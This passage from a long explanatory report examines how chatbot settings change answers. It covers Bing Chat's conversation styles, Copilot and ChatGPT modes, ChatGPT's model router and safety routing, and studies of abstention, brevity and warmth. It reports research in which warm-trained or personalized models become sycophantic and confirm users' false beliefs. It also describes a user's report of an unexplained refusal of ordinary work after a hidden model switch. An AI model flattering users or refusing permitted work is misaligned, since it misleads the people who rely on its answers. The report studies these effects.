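Another Japanese study gives some reason to doubt that Creative ran at a higher temperature. *Evaluation of GPT-based large language generative AI models as study aids* (2025) asked all three styles the same questions from Japan's licensing exam for dietitians several times. It scored how much the answers to each question varied, from 0 when every answer was the same to a maximum of 2.32. Creative averaged 0.67, Precise 0.84 and Balanced 1.33. All else being equal, a higher temperature should have made Creative's answers vary more than those of the other styles, but they varied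 least. However, exam questions with one right answer may hide some of the effect.

### Evidence in favor of Precise

The dietitian study is also the best evidence for Precise. It found that Precise had high overall accuracy, and that both Precise and Creative answered a high proportion of questions correctly on every attempt. Balanced, the default and the style most people used, was the weakest of the three in this test rather than a midpoint between the other two. It gave fewer correct answers and was the least consistent. A student who switched from Balanced to either of the other styles would probably have gained something.

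The difference between exam and supplement questions could explain the conflicting results. The exam covers settled textbook knowledge, so a style that stays close to its sources will often be right. With supplement questions, staying close to the sources brings in advertising claims.

In a third study, *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots a German test of teamwork, which involved picking the best and worst of four responses to a difficult situation. Precise tended not to commit to one option, so the researchers used Balanced instead. In the supplement test, however, Creative more often declined to take a side. Neither style was consistently more cautious, so a user could not have learned from one subject what to expect in another.

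Other researchers chose the style whose name suited their task. *Efficacy of AI Chats to Determine an Emergency*, which compared chatbots' judgments of medical cases, used Precise for every question put to Bing. Without results from the other styles, the study can't show whether Precise helped.

### One model or several?

It is unclear what the switch changed inside the product. Liu and colleagues write that all three styles used the same model and search results and differed mainly in how they presented those results. Their sources for this claim are a university help page and another outside guide, not Microsoft.

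A comment in a July 2024 discussion on Microsoft's community site, *Disaapearance of More Precise and More Creative Options*, suggests instead that choosing a style could mean choosing a model. A user passed on an explanation from Microsoft support that the company had removed the selector to spare people the "cognitive overhead of model selection" and wanted Copilot to choose the right model itself. However, this account is secondhand, and support staff may use "model" loosely.

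Parakhin's remarks about speed are also hard to explain by presentation alone. Longer answers take longer to produce, which would account for Creative being slow. But Balanced was faster than Precise, which was supposed to give the shortest answers. Perhaps Balanced used a smaller model for some questions, or Precise did more work before answering.

The styles were requested settings if they only added different instructions to the model's input, but partly enforced if they also changed the model or its temperature.

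### How the styles disappeared

Users lost the styles at different times. In May 2024 a user of Microsoft's Edge browser asked *Why does Copilot's conversation style option leave only "more Balanced" ?* (2024). By July, a user who relied on Precise for mathematics and programming had lost the choice on both phone and computer. Setting the region to the United States restored it, but only on the phone. Another user could still select Precise at work but not at home. Mittelstädt and colleagues still describe all three styles as available in an article published that November.

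The user who started the July discussion had found no official notice and wondered whether the change was a bug or a way to sell the paid version. A paying customer then complained, "I am only getting the creative one and not the more precise one." With the menu and the colors gone, the customer could judge the style only from the answers. That method is unreliable, since the more guarded answers in the supplement test came from Creative. Creative may also no longer have existed as a separate style.

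Someone else in the discussion claimed that typing "creative", "balanced" or "precise" into a question worked as well as the old selector. They didn't report testing this, and a typed instruction could not restore anything the selector had changed outside the model's input.

### What Copilot offers now

Copilot no longer has a switch named for accuracy. Most of its newer modes concern how long the model thinks or what kind of task it takes on. As of July 2026, Microsoft listed five for personal users:

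- Quick response, for immediate, straightforward answers
- Think Deeper, which takes up to 10 seconds
- Study and learn, which guides the user toward an answer
- Smart, which decides for itself how long to think
- Search, for current information from the web, with citations

A selected mode stayed on until the user turned it off. In the workplace version, Microsoft introduced a shorter menu of Auto, Quick response and Think deeper, with Auto as the default (Microsoft, 2025). The user's choice carried over from one chat to the next, so a mode chosen for one question could still be on for an unrelated one. In July 2026 the menu stopped showing the names of individual models, according to Chris Menard Training's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Model Picker Changed* (2026), so users could see less of what ran behind each option.

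The arrangement changed again within weeks. On August 18, Microsoft began moving personal users into the same app as its workplace customers. Freedman (2026) reported in *Microsoft revamps Copilot with new tools, support for frontier models* that the company reorganized Copilot in September around three parts called Home, Code and Autopilot. Home has a switch between Chat, which answers questions and writes drafts, and Cowork, which takes on tasks with many steps. Microsoft (2026) scheduled its worldwide release for November. Autopilot is an agent that keeps working in the background, and Microsoft planned to give it to early-access customers that month.

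Cowork also has an effort control with Light, Medium and High levels, according to DeltaPulse's *Microsoft Copilot* (2026). Users can again choose between named models too. According to Microsoft's *Available today* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol is available to eligible users in both Chat and Cowork, while GPT-6.2 Astra is available in Cowork but only to early-access customers in Chat. Moving from Cowork to Chat may therefore change the model as well as the kind of task.

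Names such as Quick response and Think Deeper have an advantage over Precise because users can check them against something they can see. Proely (2026), in *Why is the Think deeper model in the Microsoft Copilot app*, complained in February that Copilot did not spend any longer reasoning with Think Deeper selected. Proely may have been wrong about the cause, but could notice the missing delay. Someone who asked Bing Chat about garlic in Precise and got a confident yes had no comparable sign that anything was wrong.

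## Accuracy instructions and personality presets: what they change in the answers

Microsoft's Precise style could fail users by not making answers more accurate. A style called Friendly may make answers friendlier but also make more of them wrong, which users would have no reason to expect from the name. Experiments since 2025 provide evidence of both problems, although few test the settings that companies actually offer.

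### What an accuracy instruction can do

Telling a model to be accurate doesn't give it new knowledge. The model may check its work, or search the web if the product allows it. Otherwise, its main way to reduce errors is to decline questions it would probably get wrong, which researchers call abstention. Abstention also withholds some answers that would have been right.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, express this trade-off as a scoring rule. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ points, and abstaining scores 0. If the model has a probability c of being right, its expected score for answering is

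c − λ(1 − c).

This is above zero when c is greater than λ/(1 + λ). The model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure with a penalty of 1, 80 percent with a penalty of 4, and 99 percent with a penalty of 100.

Suppose the tenant asks 100 questions about renting. The assistant is 95 percent sure of its answers to 60, 70 percent sure of 20, and 40 percent sure of the remaining 20. Suppose also that these percentages are accurate, so 57 of the first 60 answers are right, along with 14 of the next 20 and 8 of the last 20.

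| When the assistant answers | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 79 | 21 | 0 | 58 | −5 |
| Only when more than 50% sure | 71 | 9 | 20 | 62 | 35 |
| Only when more than 80% sure | 57 | 3 | 40 | 54 | 45 |

Moving from the first row to the last removes 18 wrong answers and 22 right ones. That tradeoff is good for a tenant who could lose a home over a wrong deadline, but someone collecting ideas to check later would do better with the middle row. The name "Strict accuracy" fits both thresholds, so the tenant can't tell from it how sure the assistant has to be before it answers.

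### Whether models abstain when told to

Wang and colleagues stated the penalty in the prompt and varied it from 0.1 to 100. They tested models from several companies on school mathematics, graduate-level science and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. If the models had followed the scoring rule, they would have abstained more as the penalty rose.

The models answered almost every question, even when abstaining often was clearly the best strategy. Their accuracy and reported confidence hardly changed. The researchers then explicitly told the models to use that confidence in deciding whether to answer, but this made almost no difference.

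Enforcing the rule after the models had answered, instead of asking them to follow it, did help. Wang and colleagues discarded any answer whose reported confidence fell below the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 or more, this improved the scores of all ten models in their main comparison. GPT-5-nano's score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty.

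Even with the rule enforced, all ten models still scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering. The rule depends on the model's own estimate of its confidence, so software that reliably applies an 80 percent threshold will still let through a wrong answer that the model labels 95 percent certain. On this exam the estimates were poor. GPT-4.1-mini reported an average confidence of 91 percent, and its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 84 percentage points.

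The questions in Humanity's Last Exam are much harder than those most people ask. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may respond better to penalties. Stating a confidence threshold instead of a penalty may also work better, since the model doesn't have to calculate the threshold itself. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a test with stated thresholds from 0 to 100 percent on 1,000 multiple-choice questions.

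The prompt's wording mattered a great deal in that test. The prompt written for GPT-4o had little effect on Google's Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5 percent of questions until the threshold reached 80 percent, and on only about a third above that. When the researchers tried other wordings, 13 of 20 prompts led Gemma to abstain more than 80 percent of the time at a threshold of 100 percent. A company that changes the model behind an accuracy style could therefore weaken it without changing its name or instructions.

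### Instructions to be brief

Bing Chat's screen described the Precise setting as factual and concise. These aims can conflict, because correcting a false assumption usually takes more words than going along with it.

*Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, comparing neutral system prompts with ones that requested short answers. Some questions were based on stories from satirical websites. One asked which country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A good answer had to reject the premise. Three other models judged the answers by majority vote.

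Asking for short answers significantly affected 11 of the 17 models, and their resistance to misinformation fell by up to 20 percent. The researchers worded each kind of prompt in several ways, so the result probably doesn't depend on one particular phrase. They suggest that short answers leave out the nuance and justification needed to reject a false claim.

Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, seems to find the opposite. Large models gained 26 percentage points in accuracy when Hakim limited their answers to 50 words on mathematics problems and 10 words on reading questions, while small models lost about 3 points. Hakim argues that large models often introduce mistakes by writing too much.

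This result is much less general than it looks, because Hakim tested brevity on only 115 of the 1,485 problems, those where large models had done worse than small ones. The large models were already failing those problems under the ordinary prompt, so almost any change of prompt had a good chance of helping. The experiment doesn't show how many of the other 1,370 problems the same models would have started to get wrong if told to be brief. Even among the selected problems, brevity did not help large models catch up with small ones on reading passages, where a good answer may have to combine several sentences. Demanding the answer without any working lowered accuracy for both large and small models.

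The two results are compatible. A word limit can stop a model from overcomplicating a simple problem, but also from explaining that a question makes no sense. Users who choose a concise style mainly to save reading time cannot tell which effect they are getting.

### ChatGPT's personalities

ChatGPT includes brevity among its personality presets. Under "Base style and tone", users can keep Default or choose Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient or Cynical. Efficient gives direct answers "without extra words", while Friendly is warm and chatty. OpenAI says a new choice applies to all of a user's chats, including existing ones.

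A second set of controls lets users set warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis to More, Default or Less. OpenAI announced them on December 19, 2025, when some users were complaining about the tone of its GPT-5.2 model, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. iClarified's *OpenAI Adds Granular Personality and Tone Controls to ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the controls extended the base styles introduced with GPT-5.1 the month before.

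OpenAI tells users that changing the personality does not affect what ChatGPT can do or the safety rules it follows, and that it "only guides how ChatGPT communicates". OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the warmth and other controls as a way to "adjust the vibe" while keeping "the same capabilities", and says that reducing warmth does not change the length or completeness of answers. OpenAI does not promise on either page that every personality gives equally accurate answers, but a user could easily read the pages that way.

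OpenAI's descriptions of the personalities cover content as well as tone. Friendly should bring out trade-offs and sometimes ask a clarifying question, Candid should point out risks and gaps, and Efficient may occasionally cite references. OpenAI's sample answers also differ in content. Every personality says that ants farm fungi, but only Quirky adds that they were doing it while dinosaurs were alive. When asked whether a raccoon could learn to use a tennis racket, Default answers "Technically… maybe" and Candid answers "not really".

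A TechRadar reviewer spent a weekend with the controls and reported in *ChatGPT’s new personality settings let you pick the vibe* that they "do exactly what they say on the tin". That kind of trial can show that setting warmth to "More" produces warmer answers. Testing whether it also changes accuracy requires asking questions with known answers and counting the errors.

### Training models to be warm

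Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) did such a count for models they had trained themselves and reported it in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong.

The researchers collected 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to make ChatGPT's 3,667 replies warmer while preserving their meaning and facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o and four open models with 8 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each original model and its warm version answered the same questions from four tests.

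| Test | What it covers | Increase in errors after warmth training |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 percentage points |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

On average, warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points. The abstract gives a much higher range of 10 to 30 points. The original models' error rates were between 4 and 35 percent, depending on the test, so even a 7.43-point increase is large.

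When the researchers added a sentence expressing sadness to the question, the gap in error rates between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points. When they added a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, warm training added 11 points of error. The gap shrank to about 5 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on one test. A company that ran only those tests before releasing a warmer model would probably miss the problem. The warm models' replies were about 16 percent shorter, but that doesn't explain the problem, because adjusting for length reduced the average effect only to 6.99 points.

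To check whether any extra training would have done similar damage, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold, direct style. The retrained models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, which suggests that the warmth caused the damage.

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026). They rebuilt the training data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and added a version that kept the original replies. Training on the original replies often did as much harm as training on the warm ones. Llama-3.1-8B's score on TruthfulQA fell from 0.74 to 0.65 with either version. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 0.39 to 0.25 with the original replies and rose slightly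 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the declines to a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

Model size may explain part of the disagreement. Shi and colleagues trained only models with about 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues noticed that training damaged their smallest model more easily. Their cold-style check covered three larger models but not that one. Warmth could be the main cause of the damage in large models, while almost any extra training could harm small ones. Testing unaltered replies on the larger models would help settle this.

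### From trained warmth to a preset

Training a model to be warm changes the network's internal numbers, so the warmth is built into every answer. Selecting a preset may only add instructions to the model's input, although OpenAI's help pages don't explain how ChatGPT's personalities work. The average of 7.43 points is therefore not an estimate of the effect of choosing Friendly.

Experiments with system prompts come closer to testing presets. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of their original models a prompt to be warm. The effects were smaller and less consistent across models and tests than those of training, but when users stated false beliefs, accuracy still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and up to 12 for Llama-70B. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), includes the prompt. In it, the model is told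 to behave like the user's closest and most supportive friend and, at the end, to focus on "transforming only your communication style". Some models made more mistakes despite this last instruction, which is almost the same as the assurance OpenAI gives its users.

Shi and colleagues tried eight system prompts, including one based on that warm prompt, on two models. They compared the results with those from a minimal prompt that asked for direct answers and no emotional language.

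| Model and test | Minimal prompt | Warm prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, general knowledge (TriviaQA) | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school mathematics (GSM8K) | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical reasoning (Medical-o1) | 43.4% | 21.7% |

With the same warm prompt, Llama solved far more mathematics problems but answered half as many medical questions correctly. Shi and colleagues think the detailed instructions may have helped it reason through the mathematics. If an assistant improves at one task after a change of tone, that is not a reason to trust it more with another.

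A more selective prompt avoided much of the loss in accuracy. It asked for warmth when the user's message was emotional and directness when it was factual, and GPT-4o-mini scored higher on TriviaQA with it than with any of the other seven prompts. OpenAI similarly says that Friendly's conversational style should not carry over into code the user asks for. But sycophancy remained common, even though one of the eight prompts put correctness ahead of warmth and another warned specifically against agreeing too readily. Even under the best prompt, on a test built to provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89 percent of the time and Llama 77 percent.

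*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that more agreeable personas made many models validate users' opinions more often, while other models showed no relationship or the reverse. It recommends adding an instruction such as "Be supportive but prioritize accuracy", though Shi and colleagues' results suggest this may not be enough.

These experiments mostly used models that are now old. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) is more recent, and its setup is close to a product with presets. The study used system prompts to give GPT-5.4-mini four personas, ranging from an objective one to one that put agreement ahead of factual accuracy, and had people use them to discuss opinions and get help with writing. However, the most agreeable persona was explicitly told to agree, while a preset like Friendly asks for a tone. Whether a friendly tone also makes a model agree more is still an open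 question.

None of these studies compared ChatGPT's errors under the Default and Friendly personalities. A direct test would ask each personality the same factual questions several times, with and without the user stating a false belief, and with the warmth control set to More and to Less. It would have to use the app, not just the underlying model, because the app may add other instructions. The evidence so far makes it plausible that warm presets reduce accuracy, but it doesn't show how large any effect is or whether OpenAI has prevented it.

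### Personalization changes behavior without a switch

The selected personality is only one influence on ChatGPT's tone. OpenAI notes that saved memories, details the product keeps about a user, can override or weaken a personality's visible traits. A user who has chosen Candid may therefore get answers shaped partly by months of earlier chats.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) studied such effects in real conversations. The researchers, from MIT and Penn State, had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The students sent an average of 90 messages each, about topics from coursework to cooking and stress.

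The researchers then gave five models ten requests for personal advice, based on posts from a Reddit forum where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each request ended with a question like "Was I wrong?", and an answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the answers, and its labels matched the majority of three human raters 81.5 percent of the time.

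The models answered with no background, with a student's full conversation history, or with a short memory profile that a model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no background | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
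| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

On three of the models, a profile of a few facts had a much larger effect than the whole history. But the profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues think this instruction may have mattered more than the facts. A request to personalize an answer doesn't include a request to agree with the user, and neither does a request for warmth.

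Some of the increase had nothing to do with the user, since Llama 4 Scout became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after long artificial conversations that contained no personal details. By contrast, students found that political explanations matched their own views more closely only when the model could work out those views.

The sample was small, and the researchers had to build their own memory profiles because they couldn't test the memory features of commercial products. GPT-5.1's results also show that personalization doesn't always make a model more agreeable. When it does, the effect is something like an uncommanded mode change, because the answers shift even though the user hasn't changed the personality shown in the settings. As Jain says in Zewe's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, "their behavior can change as you interact with them over time".

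### How a change of tone can go unnoticed as a change in reliability

Suppose the tenant finds the assistant curt and switches to a friendlier personality. Later the tenant writes, "I'm really worried about this rent increase. I think I have thirty days to object." Ibrahim and colleagues' warm models did especially badly on messages like this, which combine distress with a possibly false belief. The assistant sympathizes and confirms the thirty days. The tenant knows which personality is on, and the model has adopted the tone its name describes, but the tenant wrongly believes that only the tone changed.

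The tone may also make the mistake more convincing. Ibrahim and colleagues define warmth as how much a model's output leads people to infer good intentions, including trustworthiness. If a preset makes answers both warmer and less accurate, users could trust the assistant more as it becomes less reliable. When a user picks a new personality, ChatGPT applies it to every chat, so a tenant who wanted comfort about the rent would also get the new style in an older conversation about medication.

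The tenant is unlikely to discover any of this from experience. A warmer tone is obvious in the first reply, but only someone who checks many answers would notice a rise in errors. If a preset raised the error rate from 20 percent to 27.4 percent, the average increase from warmth training, the tenant would need to ask about 500 separate questions under each setting to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

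## ChatGPT's automatic model switching and its Chat and Work modes

Few people will ask hundreds of test questions to learn how a setting changes their answers. One remedy is to have the product choose the setting. In August 2025, ChatGPT began automatically choosing which of several models answered each message. By September 2026, OpenAI had withdrawn most of that system from its personal plans and redesigned its desktop app around modes that users select themselves. Many people could not find the mode they wanted.

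### The case against the model menu

In mid-2025 a paying ChatGPT user could choose among GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and several other models. The names GPT-4o and o4-mini, for example, didn't show that the first answered immediately and the second was a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the menu a "very confusing mess" at a press briefing (Fortune, 2025).

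GPT-5 replaced the list of models on August 7 with what OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) call "a single auto-switching system". Software called a router estimated how much thought each message needed and sent it to a fast model or a reasoning model. The router now made the choice that users had previously made themselves, although subscribers could override it by selecting GPT-5 Thinking.

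Figures that Altman published on August 10 suggested that the menu had worked badly. He wrote that the share of free users who used a reasoning model each day had risen from less than 1 percent to 7 percent. Among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan, it had risen from 7 percent to 24 percent. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) took this as a sign that few people had used the menu to move up from GPT-4o. Fast Company (2025) concluded that large numbers of people were not using AI to its fullest.

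The rise in reasoning-model use is weaker evidence than it looks, because a router that sends some messages to a reasoning model will increase that use even if nobody wants the longer wait. Altman did not separate the messages the router sent from those for which people had picked Thinking themselves, and he gave no measure of whether answers improved.

The starting figures are more informative. On a typical day, about 93 percent of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model, even though they were paying for access to better models. That fits Parakhin's estimate that most Bing Chat users stayed on the default style. The figures are daily, however, so on most days they leave out a subscriber who used o3 once a week for a hard problem.

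### A fault that looked like a bad model

The router broke on its first day. Altman said it was "out of commission for a chunk of the day" and that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result, according to Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025).

People trying GPT-5 that day thought they were judging OpenAI's best new model, though many of their harder questions were presumably reaching only the fast one. They could see that the answers were poor, but they couldn't tell whether the strong model had failed or had never received the question. Altman promised to make it "more transparent about which model is answering a given query", in a post that Willison (2025) reproduced. Two days later he promised that the interface would change to show which model was working, LatestLY reported.

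The confusion continued after the fault ended. In *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected online reactions, including one from a person who asked, "What is gpt5? what is the underlying router?" Another person complained that the router "just means I have to pick thinking for everything". These few comments can't show how common such views were, but the second person's strategy makes sense because always choosing Thinking removes the need to guess what the router will do, although it takes longer on easy questions.

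### How the choice went back to users

OpenAI restored manual selection within a week, then removed automatic switching in stages over the next year. The main steps appear in its release notes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| August 12, 2025 | Users can choose Auto, Fast or Thinking. GPT-4o returns to the menu for all paying users. |
| September 17, 2025 | Subscribers can set how long GPT-5 Thinking reasons: Standard or Extended, plus Light and Heavy on the Pro plan. |
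| December 11, 2025 | Automatic switching to reasoning ends for the Free and low-cost Go plans. |
| March 17, 2026 | Subscribers' menu becomes Instant, Thinking and Pro. Auto moves to a switch under "Configure". |
| June 10, 2026 | Standard, Extended and Heavy become Medium, High and Extra High. Light disappears. |
| September 14, 2026 | Automatic switching from Instant to reasoning ends for Plus and Pro. |

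In August 2025 OpenAI said that most users would want Auto. Four months later it removed automatic switching for free users "to maximize choice", although they were the group that had almost never chosen a reasoning model. OpenAI did not say in the announcement how many of them kept using one afterwards. That figure would have been a good test of Altman's argument, since the same people had now used a menu, then a router, then a manual control again.

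For part of this period, ChatGPT made several automatic choices at once. With GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, Auto switched between two models, Instant could answer with or without reasoning, and Thinking could adjust how much it reasoned. Willison found this more confusing than the original router. Even users who avoided Auto by choosing Instant could not be sure of getting an answer without reasoning.

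Manual settings also had problems. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI shortened the Standard and Light thinking times because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also shortened Extended by mistake and did not restore it until February 4. For 25 days, subscribers who chose Extended got less thinking time than before, though the label stayed the same. They knew which setting was on, and its name described its intended behavior. A careful user might have noticed the shorter waits, but thinking time varies with the question, and OpenAI warns that it isn't comparable between models.

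### Sensitive messages sent to another model

In September 2025, some subscribers noticed that ChatGPT was answering certain messages with a model they had not selected. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* quotes one subscriber who complained of "silent overrides" and "a model picker that's now basically UI theater". Users could not turn the switching off.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a statement, reproduced in full by Willison (2025), that OpenAI was testing a safety router. When a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics", the system might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. The switch was temporary and applied to one message at a time. Turley wrote that "ChatGPT will tell you which model is active when asked."

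OpenAI had first presented this kind of routing as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress", but The Decoder pointed out that Turley's description was much broader. Users also reported switches that seemed unrelated to emotion. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, one person described asking about office politics at an imaginary company and getting a refusal from what they took to be a restricted GPT-5. This is a single account, and the poster inferred the switch at least partly from the answer.

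Within days, OpenAI changed which model received sensitive messages. On October 3 it announced that GPT-5 Instant now handled signs of distress as well as GPT-5 Thinking did, so OpenAI would send these messages to Instant when the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning. Users who had learned about the routing from Turley's post now had partly outdated information.

### Compared with an autopilot

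Safety routing is an uncommanded mode change. Pilots surveyed by Sarter and Woods described a similar change, in which the autopilot stopped following the selected rate of climb in order to protect the airspeed. In both cases the designers had a serious reason to override the user, and a user's preference for GPT-4o isn't enough to decide which model should reply to someone in crisis.

Automatic overrides are easier to notice and predict in a cockpit than in ChatGPT. The cockpit display shows the new mode, although pilots often miss the change, whereas a ChatGPT user had to suspect a switch and then ask. Pilots can also learn and monitor the airspeed range outside which the autopilot switches modes, while the category "sensitive and emotional topics" gives ChatGPT users no such defined boundary.

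ChatGPT's automatic switch has the advantage of being brief, since ChatGPT can return to the selected model at the next message. By comparison, a pilot who misses a mode change may fly in the wrong mode for several minutes.

But the short duration also undermines Turley's remedy. Suppose the tenant writes in despair about losing the apartment, gets an oddly formal reply, and asks, "Which model are you?" That question is a new message and isn't emotional, so the router may send it to the usual model. ChatGPT could then correctly name the active model, and the tenant would wrongly conclude that the same model had written the formal reply. Labeling each answer with the model that wrote it would avoid this. Someone who has just described a crisis might take the label as a rebuff, which is a reason to word it gently.

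In July 2026, ChatGPT also switched users to a smaller model, GPT-5.5 Instant Mini, when they reached their limit on GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI left the smaller model out of the menu because it was only a fallback, so users could be talking to a model they could not have selected.

### The app that hid Chat

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent that can spend hours on a task and produce finished documents, spreadsheets and websites. The same day it released a desktop app combining Work, ordinary Chat and Codex, its tool for programmers. Users were supposed to choose among these themselves, unlike with the earlier automatic model switching.

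The new app made that hard. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI tweaks chat access in the ChatGPT app for Mac*, a prominent menu offered Work and Codex, while a less prominent button opened Chat in a floating window. From that window, users could not access their existing conversations or Projects, which are folders for related chats and files.

The modes differed in what they could do, where they ran and which history they showed. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) explains that Work on the desktop could use the computer's files and apps, including by clicking, typing and moving files. On the web and on phones, Work ran on OpenAI's computers. The two versions had separate histories at launch, so a task begun on a phone did not appear on the desktop. Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI's explanation of this arrangement as one that failed to make it clear.

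The division between Chat and Work was never strictly one between talking and acting, although the names suggest it. Since June, Chat had been able to send email for subscribers who connected a Gmail or Outlook account. In August it also became able to search for and book restaurant tables, which Work could not do. Chat could not move files around the computer, but a user who chose it because it sounded safer would have been wrong to assume that it could only produce text.

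### Trouble finding a mode is not mode confusion

The user who started the forum thread *Chat mode missing in the new ChatGPT macOS app (26.707.31428)* had signed out, reinstalled the app and restarted the computer, but Chat was still missing. Another user there had more than two years of important projects that the app no longer showed. A software engineer working on a payment system had to keep returning to the browser for months of saved context. Some users also found that the update had removed the old app, which OpenAI had renamed ChatGPT Classic and said they could keep using.

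Most of these people knew they were in Work or Codex, and they were complaining about being there. They needed a way to leave, so a larger "Work" label would not have helped them.

A few reports come closer to false belief. One person wrote that users' accounts had been "essentially deleted", although others in the thread confirmed that the same chats were intact on the web. Another noticed an item called "Chat" in the sidebar but took it for part of Codex, when it may have been the button they were looking for. That person was right about which mode was active but may have been wrong about what the button would do.

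The thread doesn't show that mode confusion was rare. People complain about a missing button because they can see it's missing, but someone who asked Work a quick question, thinking it was Chat, might notice only that their usage allowance ran down faster.

### What OpenAI changed a week later

Thibault Sottiaux, who led the merger of the apps, acknowledged the criticism the day after the launch, and the fixes arrived on July 16. In a post quoted in Digital Trends' *OpenAI patches ChatGPT desktop after user backlash over its recent redesign*, he wrote that there were things OpenAI "didn't get totally quite right on the first try".

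| | At launch | After the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching Chat | Small button and floating window | Toggle between Chat and Work at the top of the page |
| Existing chats and Projects | Missing from the Chat window | In the sidebar |
| Work tasks run on OpenAI's computers | Absent from the desktop app | Shared across web, phone and desktop |
| Work tasks run on the user's computer | Stay on that computer | Stay on that computer |
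| Codex | In the same menu as Work | Separate view with its own history |

According to OpenAI's *Moving to the new ChatGPT desktop app*, Chat and Work conversations now also appear together in one list called Recents. This solved the problem people had complained about, but it may have introduced a smaller one. Users could previously tell a conversation's mode from the list it was in. Now they have to check the toggle or filter the list.

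### How switching works now

As of early December 2026, ChatGPT no longer automatically switches users on its personal plans from a fast answer to a reasoning one. Plus and Pro subscribers choose a level from Instant upward, and users on the Free and Go plans can press a Think button. Changing the level can also change the model. In Chat, subscribers get GPT-6 Sol from Instant through Extra High, but the option called Pro uses GPT-6 Astra. Work and Codex have their own selection of models, so moving from Chat to Work can change the model as well as the tools.

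ChatGPT still makes some choices automatically. It can switch models for safety, and a feature called Fast answers, introduced in April, gives quick replies to common factual questions without using the user's memories or past chats. Users can turn Fast answers off.

In early November, OpenAI also announced plans to merge the Chat and Work tabs so that people could ask questions and get things done without switching, as Mangalam (2026) reported in *OpenAI is merging Chat and Work into one ChatGPT experience*. Codex will stay separate, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI计划合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，Codex仍保持独立* (2026).

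By November 24, a small group of Pro subscribers had a version of ChatGPT that merged the Chat and Work modes. 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI合并ChatGPT聊天与工作模式，重度用户或更快耗尽使用额度* (2026) that the two modes will share one usage allowance, which OpenAI planned to introduce more widely in December. Some subscribers worried that they would get less use of the advanced models for the same price. OpenAI expected only a few heavy users to run out sooner, and conversations with Instant will not count toward the allowance.

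### Who should choose?

The best argument for automatic choice is that most people will not choose a model themselves, and for them even a mediocre router is better than keeping the default. Suppose 20 of the tenant's 100 questions about renting need careful reasoning. A tenant who never opens the menu gets a fast answer to all 20. A router that correctly identifies three-quarters of them sends 15 to the reasoning model. Always selecting High would cover all 20, but the tenant would wait needlessly on the other 80.

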